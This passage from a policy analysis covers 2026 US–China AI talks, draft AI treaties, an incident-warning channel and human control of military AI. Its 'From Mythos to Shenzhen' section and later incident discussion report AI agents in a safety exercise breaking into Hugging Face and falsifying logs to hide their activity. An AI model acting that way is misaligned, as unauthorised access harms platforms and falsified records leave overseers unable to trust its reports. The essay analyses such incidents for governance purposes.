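The experts of 1958 could settle an argument about detection ranges overnight by checking measurements from past tests. It is hard to see how AI experts could settle a dispute about dangerous autonomy so quickly.

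### Sanctions, export controls and suspicion

A dispute in 2026 showed that politics can interrupt even ordinary scientific contact. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main meetings for AI research. CoinGeek, a technology news site, reports that NeurIPS refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions and barred them from reviewing others' work. The China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese scientific organisations then shunned the conference.

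Weeks later, 16 societies affiliated with the association launched their own initiative on AI governance. In a joint document quoted by the state news agency Xinhua, they opposed "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles,'" and unreasonable monopolies. They were defending scientific exchange but also repeating the Chinese government's complaints about American policy. The association works under Communist Party leadership, so its protest is weak evidence of what individual researchers thought.

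Cold War scientists took part in boycotts too, but the Federation of American Scientists could still accept Velikhov's invitation to Moscow even though it had joined one. Conference organisers who fear breaking sanctions law are less free to make exceptions.

Export controls create a similar problem for private conversations. Under US law, sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner can count as an export, though published research is generally exempt. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed new export controls involving Anthropic, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. An American who works on a controlled model may therefore be able to discuss its published test results with a Chinese colleague, but not the unpublished details that would explain them.

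The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese competitors of copying their models by training on large numbers of the models' answers, a practice called distillation. A Chinese safety researcher who sends an American model thousands of test questions might look to the company much like someone trying to copy the model.

Both sides have reasons to suspect the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, argued that dialogue lets Washington understand China's vulnerabilities, and mentioned exploiting them (Chow 2026, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Khrushchev was similarly suspicious of Open Skies. A social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

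### Stronger or weaker than Pugwash?

Today's networks have several advantages over the Cold War channels. Many participants had years to get to know one another before the alarming AI incidents of 2026. They can read each other's research as soon as it appears, and some have worked in the same institutions. Yao taught at American universities for decades and Zhang was a Microsoft executive, whereas most Soviet weapons physicists had little chance to work with Americans. Today's networks also have several channels, so contact can continue if one fails.

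The networks also have weaknesses that more meetings would not fix. The scientists in IDAIS understand the technology better than most of the Brookings–Tsinghua participants, who have more experience of defence and diplomacy. Neither group can speak for AI companies. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings dialogue, says it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Mutual interest may be enough to keep people talking, but it is less useful when one side cannot examine an accident and has to believe the other's account of it.

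State supervision of Chinese experts probably makes it harder to build trust with them but easier to reach their government through them, as it did with Soviet delegations to Pugwash. *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* identifies Fu, the founding chair of Tsinghua CISS, as a former vice foreign minister.

Access in Washington looks less certain. Edelman, Hass and Kahl served Democratic presidents, and their experience does not guarantee them a hearing in the Trump administration. Chinese and American scholars have discussed AI risks with Senator Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua AIIG), but a senator cannot negotiate an agreement.

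On balance, AI experts are better placed than the early Pugwash scientists to exchange ideas and explain their governments' concerns. But they are less able to settle an urgent technical dispute, because they lack agreed measurements and may not have the relevant company data.

### Missing evidence of access

Several public statements resemble what governments later did, but it is hard to tell whether they had any influence. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, told China Daily on 24 September 2026 that the two countries could decide which AI incidents require notification and set up regular talks between officials and technical experts. Just afterwards, the governments announced a channel for AI incidents. He may have influenced the plan, but a comment in a state newspaper just before a summit could equally reflect what officials had already decided. Kyle Chan of Brookings had suggested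 official channels and limited sharing of incident information by May, which left more time to influence the plan. But so many people were calling for cooperation by then that at least one proposal was likely to match what governments did.

The same problem applies to ideas about the dangers of AI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports. Yao had called for attention to "existential risks" more than a year earlier. There is no public evidence that he or his foreign colleagues influenced the article, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's own view.

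Better evidence would include records of who briefed officials after each meeting, what the officials asked for, and whether negotiators used the experts' papers. Edelman argues that Track II is useful partly because governments have "total deniability" about its results. That secrecy protects the participants, but it also keeps outsiders from telling an influential dialogue from one that officials ignore. The evidence that Skobeltsyn reached the Soviet leadership in 1946 is a letter that historians found much later. If the two governments publish rules for reporting AI incidents, anyone could test the experts' influence sooner by comparing the definitions in those rules with the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary and Liu's proposal.

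## Draft AI agreements and the US–China talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In November, according to an American official, their presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. By then, researchers had published a full draft treaty on advanced AI, but neither agreement includes any of the treaty's limits.

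### What officials could have tabled

The most finished draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would control three things:

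- **Training.** Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of calculations the chips perform. A run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could exceed 10²⁴.
- **Chips.** Governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as manufacturers produce them.
- **Research.** Countries would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to reveal violations.

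The upper limit is lower than what some companies have already used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. Suppose an AI chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. A hundred such chips would reach the upper limit in 58 days and the lower one in 14 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to find groups of about a hundred chips, which are much easier to hide than the data centres used to train the leading models.

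An appendix gives the full text of an example agreement, so the draft reaches the third degree of readiness, although verification is still only planned. The four authors, who all work at MIRI, acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, but they want measures ready for when leaders decide to act, which is Kingdon's argument for preparing a solution early.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a more permissive treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold if they passed audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposal is a worked-out design, the second degree, with recommended provisions but no drafted articles. None of the three represents a Chinese institution.

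The power to pause would depend on tests that are not yet reliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite Britain's AI safety institute, which has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also show that earlier proposals for where oversight should begin differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

A government that accepts a limit will also want to know when it ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it.

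A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke based this period on the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But a member planning to leave could use the same four months to build its own data centre and start training on the day its obligations ended.

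Proposals for incident notification would require much less and are less developed. American and Chinese experts have separately suggested what a warning system should cover but have not published a joint text.

| Proposal | Treaty language | Verification | Authors | Degree of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Full example text | Chip tracking and monitoring, on paper | Four at one American institute | 3 |
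| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | None | Audits, on paper | Two at a Dutch organisation, one independent | 2 |
| Finke, July 2026 | None, but specific exit terms | Relies on other proposals | One, with Swiss and American affiliations | 2, for the exit terms only |
| Incident notification, 2026 | None | None worked out | Americans and Chinese, separately | 1 |

### From Mythos to Shenzhen

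In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from public release because hackers might exploit it. This event counts as a shock because it alerted governments to a leap in capability. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from "non-state actors".

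VOA reports that in July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. The US and Chinese governments had already planned their talks by then, so this second shock cannot explain why they decided to talk.

On 20 September Washington proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents. That month Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a first discussion of AI, which China's commerce ministry described as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)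 said that the next round would follow in November.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use that round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, and in Shenzhen he had spoken against "any form of globalist regulation".

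United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported around 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Where the incident channel came from

The idea of a crisis channel was much older than the September agreement. The Moscow–Washington hotline was an obvious model, and Kyle Chan of Brookings had suggested a similar hotline for AI. But there is no public evidence that negotiators worked from anybody's draft.

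The two countries had not settled the details. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short, so the countries would take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian). The account, which is on social media and linked to China's state broadcaster, itself declared that the "policy window" had opened and that the remaining question was how to proceed.

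The July break-in probably influenced what the governments agreed to discuss. In May, Bessent emphasised criminals and other non-state actors. After the September summit, he also mentioned uncontrollable AI agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The change fits the view that a shock can redirect talks already under way, but the timing alone does not prove that the break-in caused it.

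By mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian wanted rules for models that escape or go out of control, along with a reporting deadline, a list of information to share and consequences for failing to report.

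Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government that receives a warning may not be able to tell which has happened, because an attacker could claim that its agent had escaped. The sender would need to provide evidence, but the July agents had falsified their logs, so a government could pass on a company's records in good faith and still mislead the other side.

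The September agreement came less than three months after the break-in, even though nobody had published a design for the channel. This counts against the claim that governments need a design before they can agree. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel required neither side to give up much. The governments also left the hard part for later, as in the Pandemic Agreement, so the lack of preparation may still delay a working system.

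The governments also chose a warning system, the least developed of the available proposals, over MIRI's full draft treaty. This supports the explanation that cost and politics matter more than readiness. MIRI's draft would stop companies from training models like those they already sell, while a warning system would let both countries continue training them.

Experts disagree about how US–China competition affects the talks. Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. Both may be right, since a secure lead can make one country more willing to talk even if the other expects to catch up and so has little reason to accept limits. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to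 the most the relationship could support.

### Humans in military decisions

The understanding on military AI is harder to assess because no official text exists. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

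The Chinese account was more general. In the version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it could equally apply to a commercial chatbot.

The clearest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle is the same, and Xi took part in both conversations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes the resemblance, and also that Bessent described a wider range of military operations. Without a text, nobody can tell from the wording whether officials extended the 2024 statement or arrived at a similar idea independently.

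Extending the principle beyond nuclear weapons makes it much less precise. Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are rare and pass through a few senior people. Armed forces make far more decisions about drones, air defence and intelligence, and software already helps with many of them. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approves an operation and software chooses the targets. Centrum.cz notes that the American government has not said which it means.

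Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule requiring human review may change little if an officer has two seconds to review each target.

In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. For now it is at most a shared principle, less specific than the presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991, in which each leader publicly named the weapons he would withdraw.

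### Preparing for the next warning shot

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an incident serious enough to alarm governments but not catastrophic. The historical cases and the talks of 2026 suggest several ways to prepare for one.

Proposals are more useful if governments can adopt one part without the rest. Britain separated biological from chemical weapons, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests. MIRI's draft includes a staged plan that builds up to the full agreement, which gives officials somewhere to start. A notification rule or an exchange of testing methods could stand alone. Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange Bessent described on 10 November. But small agreements can create an illusion of progress, as Khrushchev warned about the partial test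 ban, so each part should be worth having even if nothing follows it.

Americans and Chinese should write these parts together. They could begin with a one-page incident report, which would require them to agree on what happened, which systems are at risk, what the company has done to stop it and how certain it is. The Chinese suggestions about deadlines and the American ones about triggers already cover much of this. A joint page would be more useful to officials than two separate lists. Officials could also learn from disagreements over its wording where a real warning might fail.

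A trial should then test whether the page works. Two companies could simulate an escaped agent on dedicated computers, and their governments could time how long the warning took to reach the right person in the other capital. The exercise should include a case where the company's first report is wrong. Liao complained that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and such exercises could supply some.

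Chip monitoring needs trials too. The first step in MIRI's plan is to check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Specialists from both countries could try to tell the difference at a data centre in a third country, without access to the model. A result would be more convincing if the team came from the rival country, as with the trial inspections of chemical plants.

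Somebody in each government must also be responsible for the proposal between summits. The Fermi–Rabi pledge of 1949 had no such official behind it. Bessent and He are senior officials who lead the AI talks, but both are also responsible for trade. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao suggested in May that discussing computer chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade consultations gives it a regular venue, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Triolo recommended dedicated technical staff for the incident channel, and they could keep working during such a dispute.

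Finally, a draft needs a timetable for revision. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at MIRI's upper limit would match a model that originally needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2023 treaty proposal under which members would meet at least once a year to review its threshold. Other researchers they cite would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Diplomats could not renegotiate a treaty that often, so the text would have to let a technical body change the threshold within agreed bounds.

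### Objections to preparing drafts

A draft may become obsolete even with revisions. A treaty that limits training runs would not cover a new way of improving models that needed little computing power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could make their proposal less effective. This objection applies more strongly to detailed technical limits than to notification rules. A duty to warn another country that an agent has entered its hospitals would still make sense if developers changed how they trained the agent.

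A finished text can also put off a government that had no part in writing it. The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, but Chinese officials could still distrust a plan that Americans wrote and that opens Chinese data centres to inspection. American officials also have a reason to reject it, since its authors admit that it would give up the American lead in AI. Publishing a complete treaty may help find technical problems, but officials could start negotiations with a page they write together and keep the longer text as a source of ideas.

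The most serious objection is that plans for competition are also ready, and a government can carry them out alone. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. On the day he announced the joint guardrails, Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all and promised to penalise companies that build data centres abroad. After another incident like the July break-in, the United States could tighten its export controls on its own, but a warning system would need China's cooperation.
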